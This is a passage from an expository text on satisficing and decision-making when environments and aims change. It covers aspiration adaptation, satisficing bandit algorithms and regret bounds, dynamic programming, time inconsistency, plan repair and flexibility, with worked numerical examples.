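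Payoffs in their model are fixed, but the comparison it describes is also useful when payoffs change. If moving costs 12 and brings in 2 more a week, an agent that counts the full cost should move only if the gain will last at least six weeks, so keeping a mediocre routine may be sensible in an environment that changes every month.

### Several aspiration levels

The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way for choosers with several goals to decide which aspiration level to lower, a question that Simon had left open. He set it out in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1998), which developed work that he and Heinz Sauermann had published in 1962. Selten's chooser has a separate level for each goal and changes one level at a time, in fixed steps. If some option meets all the current levels, the chooser tries to raise the level for the most urgent goal. If no option would meet the higher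 level, the chooser tries the next most urgent goal. If no option meets the current levels, the chooser lowers the level for one particular goal, which Selten called the retreat variable. The process ends when the chooser cannot raise any level further.

The playground plans' marks for upkeep and play were (8, 3) for A, (5, 6) for B, (4, 5) for C and (7, 5) for D. Suppose the official starts with levels of (5, 5), treats upkeep as more urgent and uses play as the retreat variable. The official can raise the upkeep level to 6 and then to 7, because plan D meets both levels. No plan meets (8, 5) or (7, 6), so the official stops and adopts D.

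Now suppose a budget change rules out D. No remaining plan meets (7, 5), so the official lowers the play level to 4 and then to 3, where A passes. A also allows the upkeep level to rise to 8, and the official adopts A. But an official with the same priorities who had started at (5, 5) after the change would have chosen B, which meets those levels and allows the play level to rise to 6. The two officials choose differently because the first started from levels set when D was still available.

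Selten's chooser never has to say how much play a given amount of upkeep is worth. The urgency order and the retreat variable partly determine the balance between them. Selten allowed both the order and the variable to depend on the current levels, so someone might protect play more strongly once it had become scarce. The theory takes these priorities as given. It describes how a person might adapt to a change, but doesn't show that the resulting plan is the right one.

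### Adjustments that lead to the best action

With a single goal, some ways of adjusting the aspiration level do lead to the best action in the long run. In *Case-Based Optimization* (1996), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler considered someone who faces the same problem repeatedly and learns about an action only by taking it. This person scores each action by summing the payoff minus the aspiration level over all the times they have taken it. An untried action has a score of 0, and they always take the action with the highest score.

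Suppose one action always pays 0.6 and another always pays 0.3. The result depends on the aspiration level:

- At 0.2, whichever action the chooser tries first has a positive score from then on, so the chooser never tries the other.
- At 0.5, the poorer action's score falls below zero and the better one's rises, so the chooser settles on the better action.
- At 0.9, both scores fall with every use, by 0.3 for the better action and 0.6 for the poorer one. The chooser keeps switching, takes the better action two-thirds of the time and averages 0.5.

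*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) applies the same score, with a fixed level, to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which each action, or arm, pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. The score makes a satisfied chooser cautious. If the level is 0.3, an arm that has averaged 0.4 over seven tries scores 0.7 and beats one that has averaged 0.6 over two tries, which scores 0.6. If the level is 0.7, neither arm is satisfactory, and the chooser prefers the one with only two tries.

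They proved that if at least one arm pays out with a probability above the level, the chooser eventually takes only such arms. They also considered regret, the shortfall between what a chooser obtained and what it would have obtained by always taking the best arm. If the level is midway between the probabilities of the best and second-best arms, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the chooser continues. The proof of this result uses approximations, and they concede in a footnote that the calculated limit may be inaccurate, although simulations supported it.

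Setting the level midway takes information about the two best arms, which is much of what the chooser is trying to learn. When Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, simulated the rule with eight arms and an unattainable level of 1.0, exploration never settled and regret grew in proportion to time, as it does at 0.9 in the example above.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's solution was to make the level both realistic and ambitious. A realistic level moves towards the highest average payoff that any action has produced so far. An ambitious level either starts very high or keeps jumping above that average, with ever longer gaps between jumps. The high levels make the chooser try every action often enough to learn what it pays. The level then settles near the best average, which only the best action can match. If the jumps never stop, the share of periods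 in which the chooser takes the best action approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. If the chooser relies on a high starting level instead, a high enough start can bring the probability of this result as close to 1 as one likes.

These results hold only if each action's payoff distribution never changes. Suppose an action has paid 0.6 for 1,000 periods and then starts to pay 0.2, while the alternative pays 0.3. The first action's average will stay above the alternative's until the chooser has used it for another 3,000 periods. The jumps in ambition don't solve this, because they become rare as the chooser accumulates a long and misleading history. An abandoned action may also improve without the chooser noticing.

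*Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021) describes the fixed-level rule as robust to changes in the environment, citing earlier work. The rule does resume exploring when the arm it has been choosing deteriorates, but past success can delay this for a long time. If the level is 0.6, an arm that has succeeded on 80 per cent of 1,000 tries has a score of 200. If its success rate then drops to 20 per cent, each further try lowers the score by 0.4 on average, so the score takes about 500 more tries to reach zero.

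A chooser could respond faster by discounting old results. Shinriki and colleagues found that the rule already does something similar for arms that the chooser has stopped using. They rewrote an arm's score as an estimate that mixes its average with the aspiration level, weighting the average by the arm's share of all tries. If an arm averaged 0.2 over 50 of the first 100 tries and the level is 0.6, its estimate is 0.4. If the chooser does not use the arm again, its estimate reaches 0.58 after 1,000 total tries. The estimate rises even though the chooser has not discounted any old results. But it never rises above 0.6 without new evidence, so the chooser does not go back to the arm while its current favourite still looks satisfactory.

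### Which benchmark to use

When rewards change, "optimal" can mean several things. Suppose one action yields 1 in each of the first 50 periods and 0 in each of the next 50, and another does the reverse. A chooser who starts with the first action and switches ten periods late earns a total of 90.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's total | Chooser's regret |
|---|---|---|
| The best single action throughout | 50 | −40 |
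| The best action in every period | 100 | 10 |

The chooser did much better than anyone who stuck to one action, and worse than someone who knew when the change would come. Both comparisons are correct, but they use different benchmarks. The best single action is a weak benchmark when that action is poor half the time. Nobody who had to learn about the change from noisy payoffs could match the best sequence of actions, so that benchmark is demanding.

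Research on changing bandits mostly uses dynamic regret, which compares the chooser with the best arm in each period. Large regret is unavoidable if payoffs can change without limit, so Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi assumed in 2014 that the arms' average payoffs change by at most D in total. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports that, under this assumption, the best achievable dynamic regret over T periods grows in proportion to D^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

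If D stays fixed as T grows, regret per period shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), so continuing for a thousand times as long cuts it to about a tenth. If D grows in proportion to T, total regret does too, and the chooser may never get closer to the best sequence. The chooser can therefore approach this benchmark only if the environment changes slowly enough to learn about.

A fairer benchmark might be the best policy for someone who knows how payoffs tend to change, but not what they will do next. In the classic version of this problem, an arm changes only when the chooser uses it. The statistician John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the chooser can find the best policy by computing a separate index for each arm, much as Weitzman later did for Pandora's boxes. In 1988, Peter Whittle considered "restless bandits", whose arms keep changing while the chooser is using others. A doctor who can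 see only a few patients a day faces this kind of problem, because the others get better or worse while they wait.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. The result holds even if the chooser knows exactly how every arm changes and chance plays no part. It concerns the worst case, and Whittle's approximate method often works well. But a best policy can exist and still be too hard to compute, so it is a poor standard for a real chooser.

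### Counting only the shortfalls

A satisficing chooser's own threshold is another possible benchmark. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) defines satisficing regret as the amount by which the chosen arm's average payoff falls below a threshold, or zero if it meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the chooser who switched ten periods late has a satisficing regret of 8, or 0.8 for each of those periods. The surpluses of 0.2 in the other 90 periods don't reduce this regret, although the chooser's average payoff was 0.9.

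Whether surpluses should count depends on the period over which the chooser needs to be satisfied. Reverdy and colleagues contrast an animal that needs a certain amount of food a day, and so can make up for a poor hour with a good one, with a chooser that needs each result to be good enough. For the second case, they define satisfaction by how often an arm delivers a payoff above a minimum.

In an unchanging environment, satisficing regret can be much easier to control than ordinary regret. Someone who wants the best arm can never stop checking the others, since an arm with a poor record may only have been unlucky. Ordinary regret must therefore grow at least logarithmically with T if the chooser starts with no information about the payoffs. Reverdy and colleagues concluded that satisficing regret must also grow logarithmically if the chooser insists on certainty that an arm is satisfactory.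 But Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, showed that it can stay below a constant whenever a satisfactory arm exists.

The later result is more reliable because Reverdy and colleagues derived their limit by assuming that the chooser must identify every satisfactory arm. A satisficer needs only one and can ignore the rest as long as that arm keeps meeting the standard. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner have since extended the approach to problems in which each action also affects the situation the chooser faces next. They point out that many tasks can be done well in many ways, none of which stands out as best.

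Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, obtained constant satisficing regret for a wider class of problems, including some with infinitely many arms. Their method uses an ordinary learning algorithm to propose a candidate arm, tries it a set number of times, then keeps using it until a cautious estimate of its average payoff falls below the threshold. If no arm meets the threshold, the method keeps the ordinary regret guarantee of the algorithm it started from. The constant depends on how far the best arm exceeds the threshold. With a finite number of arms, halving that margin at least roughly doubles the unavoidable worst-case regret. A chooser can therefore learn to meet a standard with less regret if the standard is set somewhat below the best arm's average payoff.

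Zhang and colleagues studied payoffs that change at unknown times. They divided the T periods into L stretches, with fixed average payoffs within each, and assumed that every stretch has at least one arm above the threshold. A chooser that knew when the changes would come could start afresh each time and keep its satisficing regret proportional to L. Without that knowledge, the best achievable satisficing regret is proportional to L × log T, even if there is only one change.

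The extra factor comes from the difficulty of telling a change from bad luck. Two arms, one slightly above the threshold and one slightly below, might swap places at an unknown time. A chooser that abandons its arm after a few poor payoffs will often abandon a good one. To avoid such mistakes over a long period, it must wait for stronger evidence, and if the arms have swapped, it falls short of the threshold while it waits. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that averages an arm's last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on payoffs, so that old successes don't mask a recent decline. The method drops the arm when any of these averages is clearly below the threshold, then tries all the arms in turn until one is clearly above it.

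Their title stresses the loss of the constant guarantee, but satisficing still compares well with trying to follow the best arm. If the number and total size of the changes stay fixed while T rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the limit on satisficing regret doubles. The limit on dynamic regret based on the number of changes becomes about 32 times as large, and the one based on their total size becomes 100 times as large. The comparison is not exact, because the satisficing limit assumes a fixed gap between the arms and the threshold and grows as that gap narrows. But the difference makes sense, because a chooser following the best arm must keep checking whether an arm it isn't using has improved, while a satisficer can watch the arm it is using.

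Satisficing can also help when there is little time to benefit from what one learns. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018), Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy consider a chooser who values future payoffs less than present ones and faces an unlimited supply of options, or "arms". Suppose one arm in 10,000 is among the best, one in ten is nearly as good, and each period carries a 1 per cent chance that the problem will end. The chooser can expect about 100 periods, which is far too few to find one of the best arms but plenty to find one that is nearly as good.

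### Who sets the threshold

The guarantees differ in what they assume about the standard as well as about the environment:

| Result | Where the standard comes from | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | The chooser's best average so far, with periods of higher ambition | The standard, but not the payoff distributions |
| Tamatsukuri and Takahashi | A need or outside knowledge; for finite ordinary regret, a point midway between the two best arms | Neither |
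| Reverdy and colleagues | The chooser, who must pick an attainable level | Neither |
| Feng and colleagues | Whoever poses the problem, with a fallback if the level is unattainable | Neither |
| Zhang and colleagues | The decision maker, who fixes a level that some arm always exceeds | The payoffs, but not the standard |
| Besbes, Gur and Zeevi | No threshold; the benchmark is the best arm in each period | The payoffs, within a budget |

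None of these results covers the seller whose market has weakened. Zhang and colleagues allow the arms' rewards to rise and fall, but they assume that some arm always meets the original threshold, and none of the seller's options now does. Gilboa and Schmeidler's chooser would lower the standard, but the guarantee that this leads to the best action holds only if the market doesn't change.

Shinriki and colleagues tested a rule that lowers an unattainable level as evidence accumulates. It compares the arm that has the best average with each rival, and sets a higher level when a rival might still turn out to be better. Suppose the leading arm averages 0.7, its only rival averages 0.5, and the original level is 1.0. After ten tries of the rival, the adjusted level is about 0.84. After 50 tries with the same average, it is about 0.70, close to the leading arm's average. In their simulations,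 the rule reduced regret compared with keeping the level at 1.0. But the arms' payoff probabilities did not change during a run, and the proof of finite regret for a fixed level does not apply to a level that changes. The rule also never raises the level above its starting point, so it would not help a seller whose market had improved.

Whether a chooser should lower the standard depends on what the standard is for. A seller's acceptance price reflects what buyers are likely to pay, so it should fall when the market does. The same may be true of the business targets that Minami and colleagues suggest using as aspiration levels, if a firm based them on its competitors' results. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give the example of an animal that must find food about every second day to survive, and so needs a feeding ground with a success rate of at least 0.5. If food becomes scarce and the animal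 comes to accept a rate of 0.3, it will settle for a feeding ground where it will starve. It has to keep its standard and look for other options, even risky ones. Field studies that Shinriki and colleagues cite suggest that many animals do this, since they tend to prefer variable food sources when they are getting less than they need and reliable ones when they are getting enough.

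## What a best plan means when plans are revised

The seller and the foraging animal could judge one offer or one feeding ground at a time. Many choosers instead commit to a series of actions, each of which changes what they can do later. When the environment changes, they have to decide whether to continue the series.

### Plans and policies

Suppose a town owns a lake that can hold at most 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever the crew leaves in the lake doubles by the next year, up to that limit. The lake is full, and the town wants to catch as much as possible over three years. The best plan is to catch 50 tonnes in the first year, 50 in the second and 100 in the third, for a total of 200 tonnes.

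Suppose a disease kills half the fish just before the second season, so the lake holds 50 tonnes instead of 100. A crew that keeps to the plan catches all 50 and finds nothing in the third year, for a total of 100 tonnes. A crew that leaves the lake alone in the second year can catch 100 tonnes in the third, for a total of 150.

A plan of this kind is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy gives an action for every situation that may arise. The best policy for the lake is to leave 50 tonnes of fish at the end of every year but the last, catching nothing if there are fewer than 50, and to catch everything in the last year. A crew with this policy catches the amounts in the plan if nothing goes wrong, and also responds correctly to the disease. The house seller's list of daily acceptance prices was also a policy.

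Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best policy by working backwards. In the third year a tonne of fish is worth one tonne of catch. In the second year a tonne left in the lake becomes two, so the crew should leave the first 50 tonnes and catch the rest, because leaving more would add nothing. The same reasoning then gives the best catch for the first year. At each step the planner needs only the value of the stock that an action leads to, and can ignore how the lake reached that point. If disease may or may not strike in each of 20 years, there are more than a million possible histories, but a planner who counts fish in whole tonnes needs only 2,020 entries, 101 for each year.

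"Optimal" therefore has a clear meaning for a policy, and a crew with an optimal policy never needs to replan. But the planner must have listed every situation that matters and fixed the evaluation at the start. The list grows quickly, since five features with 100 levels each give ten billion situations. It may also omit something nobody thought of. If pike reach the lake and the fish left each year halve instead of doubling, the crew should catch everything at once, but under the policy it would still leave 50 tonnes. And if the town decides it would rather look at the fish than eat them, none of the values the planner computed measure what the town now wants.

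### Planning to a horizon

A common substitute is to plan a few steps ahead, take the first step, observe the result and plan again. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, because the end of the plan moves forward with each step.

Repeatedly revising a short-sighted plan can work surprisingly well. Suppose the town wants fish indefinitely, but its planner looks only two years ahead. The best two-year plan is to catch 50 tonnes this year and all 100 next year, which would empty the lake. Next year, however, the planner again looks two years ahead, and the new plan also begins with 50 tonnes. The town therefore catches 50 tonnes every year, the most that the lake can sustain, although every plan was to empty it in the second year.

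A planner who looks only one year ahead will empty the lake immediately unless the plan gives some value to the fish left behind. The result then depends on that value:

| Value given to fish left in the lake | Catch in the first year | Catch in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 per tonne, without limit | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 per tonne for the first 50 tonnes, then none | 50 | 50 |

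If the value is too low, the crew destroys the stock. If it is too high, the crew never fishes, because every year the fish seem to be worth more in the lake. The third planner gets the right answer because the value reflects how the fish grow after the plan ends.

Simon identified this problem in 1955. He saw that choosing a strategy for a whole sequence of decisions would soon exceed anyone's capacity to compute, and suggested as "a possible middle ground" that the chooser give each decision two pay-offs, one for what they get immediately and one for the position it leaves them in. He imagined a chess game in which the players are paid after every ten moves according to the pieces they still have. A player could plan as far as the next payment, but would also have to judge the value of the position at that point. Simon compared this value to the depreciated value of an asset in economics,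 and noted that working it out precisely would mean carrying the strategy beyond the horizon, which is the work the planner chose a horizon to avoid.

Discounting makes mistakes in the value of the final position less important, as Simon also observed. At 10 per cent a year, an error of 10 in that value counts as about 6 today if the plan runs for 5 years and about 1.5 if it runs for 20. But the error counts for less only because the planner cares less about everything that happens later, which may be a poor reason to ignore it.

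The planner can set a goal for the horizon instead of assigning a value to what remains there. Requiring every plan to leave at least 50 tonnes of fish in the lake avoids having to say how much catch a tonne of living fish is worth, but somebody still has to know that 50 is the right figure. A biologist might know this for a lake. The planner of a ten-year programme for a city would have to say what condition its streets, finances and public trust should be in at the end, which is as hard as judging the programme itself.

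### New facts, new options and changed aims

The town may abandon its fishing plan because of a new fact (a disease has killed half the fish), a new option (a hatchery has begun to sell young fish) or a changed aim (residents now want a nature reserve). Someone who only saw the crew put away its nets might not be able to tell which was the reason.

One way to distinguish them is to ask whether the earlier planner would have approved of the revision if told everything the later one knows. After the disease, the earlier planner would approve, since leaving the fish to recover produces a larger catch. The same is true if the hatchery's fish are cheap enough. In both cases the two planners rank results the same way, and the old plan was reasonable given what the planner knew. But if residents now want a nature reserve, the earlier planner could learn this and still object that it will produce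 no fish. The two planners disagree about what would have been best, and more information about the lake won't settle the disagreement.

The test depends on how the planner described the aim. If the aim was always to give residents whatever they wanted, a change in their wishes is only a new fact about how to achieve it. Planners can describe some changes of aim this way, but only if the earlier planner really cared what later residents would want.

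Aims can change even when nothing unexpected happens. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) concluded that someone who plans how to spread their consumption over time, and can reconsider later, will generally not follow the plan even if all their expectations prove correct. People give less weight to a pleasure the further away it is, so its weight grows as the date approaches. Strotz's example was drinking champagne on 26 September. Its value to him would rise as the date approached if he had discounted it for being months away, but would stay the same if he valued it because that day was his birthday.

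Suppose a person gives a benefit a weight of 1 if it comes today, 0.6 if it comes in a week and 0.5 if it comes in two weeks. They can have 10 in a week or 15 in two weeks. Today these are worth 6 and 7.5, so they plan to wait for the 15. A week later, the 10 is available immediately and worth 10, while the 15 is still a week away and worth 9. They take the 10, although they have learned nothing and have no new options.

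Strotz showed that a plan that is best today is sure to remain best when reconsidered later only if the person discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra week of delay reduces a payoff's weight by the same proportion. Suppose the choice is between a payoff of 10 in one week and 15 in two weeks, with a discount factor of 0.8 a week. The 15 is ahead by 9.6 to 8 today and by 12 to 10 next week.

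Someone whose weights do not follow this pattern can deal with the conflict in two ways. Suppose the person in the example can also have 7 today. If they don't foresee their change of mind, they will refuse the 7, expecting to wait for the 15, and end up with the 10, which is worth only 6 by today's weights. If they foresee it and can bind themselves, they can secure the 15, and should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 in today's terms to do so. Strotz called this precommitment. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. If they foresee it but can't bind themselves, they should take the 7, because the 15 is out of reach. Strotz called this consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans that one will actually carry out.

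Precommitment gives the best result by today's weights, but next week the same person would rank it below taking the 10. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide between the two rankings. He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate, but each year he dies and the next brother takes over with different favourites. Strotz cautiously suggested that people judge well between dates that are all some way off, and should be free to bind themselves if the commitment starts a couple of years later. Still, calling a plan "best" is incomplete without saying whose ordering is used and at what date.

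### How often to reconsider

Even if the aim is fixed, a planner must decide how often to check whether the plan is still good. Checking takes time, but a planner who never checks may spend that time on work that has become pointless.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan, using simulated agents in a simplified version of a test environment called Tileworld. In this version, holes appear and disappear on a grid, and an agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed. A "bold" agent completed its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time re-examining plans that were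 still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

A rough calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a check takes as long as c steps, the agent checks every k steps, and a change makes its plan useless about once every m steps. Per step, the agent loses c/k to checking and, because it discovers a change k/2 steps late on average, about k/(2m) to following a useless plan. The total is smallest when

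k = √(2cm).

If a check takes 2 steps and the plan fails about once in 100 steps, the agent should check every 20 steps. If the plan fails four times as often, it should check every 10. This approximation holds only when failures are rare compared with checks, and to use it the agent needs a rough idea of how often the plan fails. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but often it has to reconsider to find out whether the plan would change.

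Tileworld is a very simple environment, and its scoring never changes. The experiments therefore cover only new facts and options, and don't show how often a planner should question the aim.

### Repairing a plan or replacing it

Once a planner decides the old plan won't work, it can repair the plan or start again. Repair seems easier, since most of the work is already done. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, tested this mathematically. They used a standard model in which a plan is a sequence of actions, each action requires certain conditions and changes others, and the goal is a list of conditions that must hold at the end.

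Modifying a plan is no easier than making a new one in the worst case, and it can be harder if the planner wants to keep as much of the old plan as possible. For some restricted kinds of problem, a computer can find a new plan quickly, but finding one that keeps the most old steps is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This is true even when the new goal differs from the old one by a single condition. It is harder because a planner starting afresh can accept any plan that works, while one trying to keep the most steps must also make sure that no other working plan keeps more.

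Requiring a revised plan to keep at least k steps of the old one, instead of as many as possible, doesn't remove the difficulty, because Nebel and Koehler proved their result for this weaker requirement too. Satisficing saves effort here only if k is low enough for an ordinary search to meet it. Nebel and Koehler observed that, in practice, planning programs reuse whatever parts of the old plan they can easily exploit.

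These results concern the worst case, and repair often does better in practice. In experiments reported in *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues found that repairing plans preserved more of the original than replanning did, and took less computation. They called the similarity between the old and new plans stability. A simple measure of instability is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If a delivery driver replaces one stop with another and keeps the rest of the route, that number is two.

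Stability matters because other people may have relied on the old plan. Suppose a new plan takes 8 hours and changes six appointments, while a repaired one takes 9 hours and changes only one. If each changed appointment counts as 0.1 extra hours of work, the new plan is better, with a total of 8.6 hours against 9.1. If each counts as 0.5, the repaired plan is better, with 9.5 against 11. The two are equal at 0.2. Nebel and Koehler similarly argued that preserving as much as possible makes sense only if dropping steps already planned carries a penalty. That penalty did not exist when the planner made the first plan, because nobody was relying on it yet. A plan can therefore be the best one to continue with even if nobody starting today would choose it.

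Later work has made the aim and methods of plan repair more precise. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) presents what it describes as the first approach guaranteed to find a plan at the smallest possible distance from the old one. The approach translates the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem that existing programs can solve. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) examines three methods for hierarchical plans, which break large tasks down into smaller ones. It finds that the methods use different definitions of plan repair, so they differ in which problems they can solve and what repairs they can make. A planner therefore has to decide what to preserve before judging which repair is best.

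### Keeping options open

A planner who expects to revise a plan can prepare by choosing a first step that leaves several others possible. The economist Tjalling Koopmans applied this idea to changing tastes in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In a contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described that work as an attempt to express formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences".

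Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a general model of the value of keeping options open. In his model, a person first picks a set of options, often called a menu, and later picks one option from it. If the person knew their future tastes, a menu would be worth as much as its best option. Kreps allowed a menu that combines two others to be worth more than either one, and showed that someone with such preferences acts as if uncertain about their future tastes.

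Suppose a city is planning a playground and wants it for children's play, as one of Milwaukee's administrators did, but there is a 0.3 chance that it will want greenery instead by the time the site is ready. The site is worth 10 if it provides what the city wants then, and 0 otherwise. A site that can only become a play area is therefore worth 7 on average, and one that can only become a garden is worth 3. A site that can become either is worth 10, so it is worth giving up as much as 3 to keep the garden possible.

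A flexible plan usually costs more and serves the current aim less well than a fixed one. Suppose concrete climbing structures are worth 10 if the city still wants play and 0 if it comes to want greenery, while a lawn with movable equipment is worth 8 either way. If p is the chance that the aim will change, the structures are worth 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than 8 when p is above 0.2. The lawn is then the better choice.

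That figure assumes that satisfying the new aim matters as much as satisfying the old one. If the city's present officials give results under the new aim only half weight, the lawn is worth 8(1 − p) + 4p, and they prefer it only if p exceeds one third. Officials who gave the new aim no weight would always choose the concrete. The value of flexibility therefore depends on how much weight planners give to aims that may later replace their own.

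In Strotz's example, the earlier planner is unwilling, and would pay to lose the option of taking 10 next week because they expect to take it. Kreps ruled this out by assuming that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) relaxed that assumption, so that a chooser can value flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explained why people do not bind themselves more often.

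Dynamic programming applies again if the chooser can list their possible future tastes and has beliefs about how likely each is. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extended Kreps's approach to long sequences of choices in this way, using the equations that Bellman's method solves. The policy then already covers changes of taste, just as it covered disease for the fishing crew.

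### When nobody can state the chance of change

The city may have no idea how likely its aim is to change. What people will pay for flexibility does not reveal the chance either. A city that will pay up to 3 to keep a garden possible might think there is a 0.3 chance of wanting one and value it at 10, or a 0.6 chance and value it at 5. For this reason, Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, the standard models cannot separate tastes from beliefs. He separates them by letting the choice of menu depend on events an observer can see.

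Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, compared the menus that people choose with what they later pick from them. This comparison identifies the probabilities if people anticipate their own tastes correctly, and can also show that they overlooked some tastes completely. But a city that has to choose now can't yet observe what people will later pick.

Economists have also read these models as accounts of unforeseen contingencies, in which a person keeps options open because they expect to be surprised. Nehring (1999) describes a preference for flexibility that reflects "anticipated unforeseen contingencies", and Dekel and colleagues interpret Kreps's analysis in a similar way. In their account, the person acts as if they had coherent beliefs about a set of possible future preferences. This describes people who already know how much flexibility they want, so a planner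 who is still deciding cannot use it to work out a probability.

Sometimes the planner doesn't need an exact probability. If the city is confident that p is below 0.15, it should build the concrete structures, and if it is confident that p is above 0.3, it should choose the lawn. But if it is confident only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.4, neither design is better across the whole range, so both are maximal.

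The city can choose between the designs without probabilities by setting an aspiration level. If it requires at least 7 under each aim, the lawn passes and the concrete fails. The max-min rule also selects the lawn, because the lawn's worst result is 8 and the concrete's is 0. That rule is less sensible when flexibility greatly lowers the result, since it would select the lawn even if the lawn were worth only 1 under each aim. With an aspiration level of 7, neither design would then pass, and the city would have a reason to look for another, as Simon's students and friends did.

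Another response is to decide now only what cannot wait, and to settle in advance what would prompt the next decision. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed a method for this, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and applied it to water management in the Rhine delta. Planners first estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objectives. They then map which measures could follow each one and which it would rule out, choose a first measure that keeps good later options open, and monitor for signs that it is time to change measures.

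Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a larger barrier would take 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town must start building when the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If the rate could reach 1.5 centimetres a year, the town should start at 20 centimetres. If it waited until 30 and the sea then rose at the faster rate, the wall would stop protecting it after about 13 years, nearly 7 years before the barrier was ready.

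The town needs a reliable upper limit on how far the sea could rise in the next 20 years, but not a probability for the sea level in 2100, which is much harder to forecast. The method is a form of satisficing, because a measure stays in place for as long as it meets its objectives, even if a better one becomes available.

Triggers work well for flood defences because planners know what to measure, and the goal of keeping the town dry is unlikely to change. They work less well for the playground. The city could agree to reconsider the design if fewer than a fifth of nearby households have children, but that share is only a proxy for what residents want from the site. They might come to want greenery even if the share stays the same. A review at fixed intervals, say every ten years, would let them say so without anyone having to predict why, though it would come too late to recover the money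 spent on the concrete.

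## Evaluating options built from many parts

The city that weighed concrete climbing structures against a lawn had two designs to compare. An architect who must say yes or no to each of 20 features, such as a fence, a sandpit and a drinking fountain, has 1,048,576 possible designs. Finding a good one among so many is hard, and judging how good any one of them is may be hard too. Either difficulty can occur without the other. A delivery driver can add up the length of a route in a minute, but may never find the shortest route through 50 addresses. A council choosing among three finished designs has no search to do, but may still argue for months about which is best.

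### Finding a good combination

Simon measured how much work satisficing could save in chess. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but when he tried a satisficing method on two middle-game positions, it left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine in each. In this method, the player picks a move that leads to a clearly won position if the opponent replies in a certain way, then examines the opponent's other replies. If one of them spoils the win, the player drops the move and tries another. The player never has to rank positions on a fine scale, but must notice when a won position has become drawn or lost.

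The estimate is weakly supported on its own, because the method's inventor tested only two positions, but later studies of chess players agree with it. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes research, begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, which found that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving, and that they remember many common patterns of pieces and know how to exploit them. Their short searches therefore rely on years of earlier learning. A beginner who recognised few won positions would have to look much further ahead to be sure of a win.

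Simon's comparison with linear programming gives satisficing less support. A planner who can test whether any feasible plan has at least a given value can find the optimum by repeating the test with different values. If the best value is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, each test can halve the remaining range, so ten tests are enough. Satisficing saves a lot of work only when the chosen standard is much easier to meet than one close to the optimum.

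The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With twenty cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Simon thought there would be too many routes for any computer, "present and prospective", and that a theory of rationality for such problems should be about efficient ways to find good routes. He was too pessimistic about computers. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points, though it took about 136 years of processor time.

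When an option is built from many parts, as a path is built from steps, much of the effort of finding the best one goes into proving that it is the best. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, point out that a program that guarantees the shortest path must both find it and verify that no shorter one exists. A program can rule out many paths at once, but verification time typically still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Someone who only wants a good path can skip the verification.

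### Rearranging blocks

The blocks world, a standard test problem in planning research, shows how much this can save. A planner must rearrange towers of blocks on a table into specified new towers, moving one block at a time. Only the top block of a tower can move, and the table has room for all the blocks.

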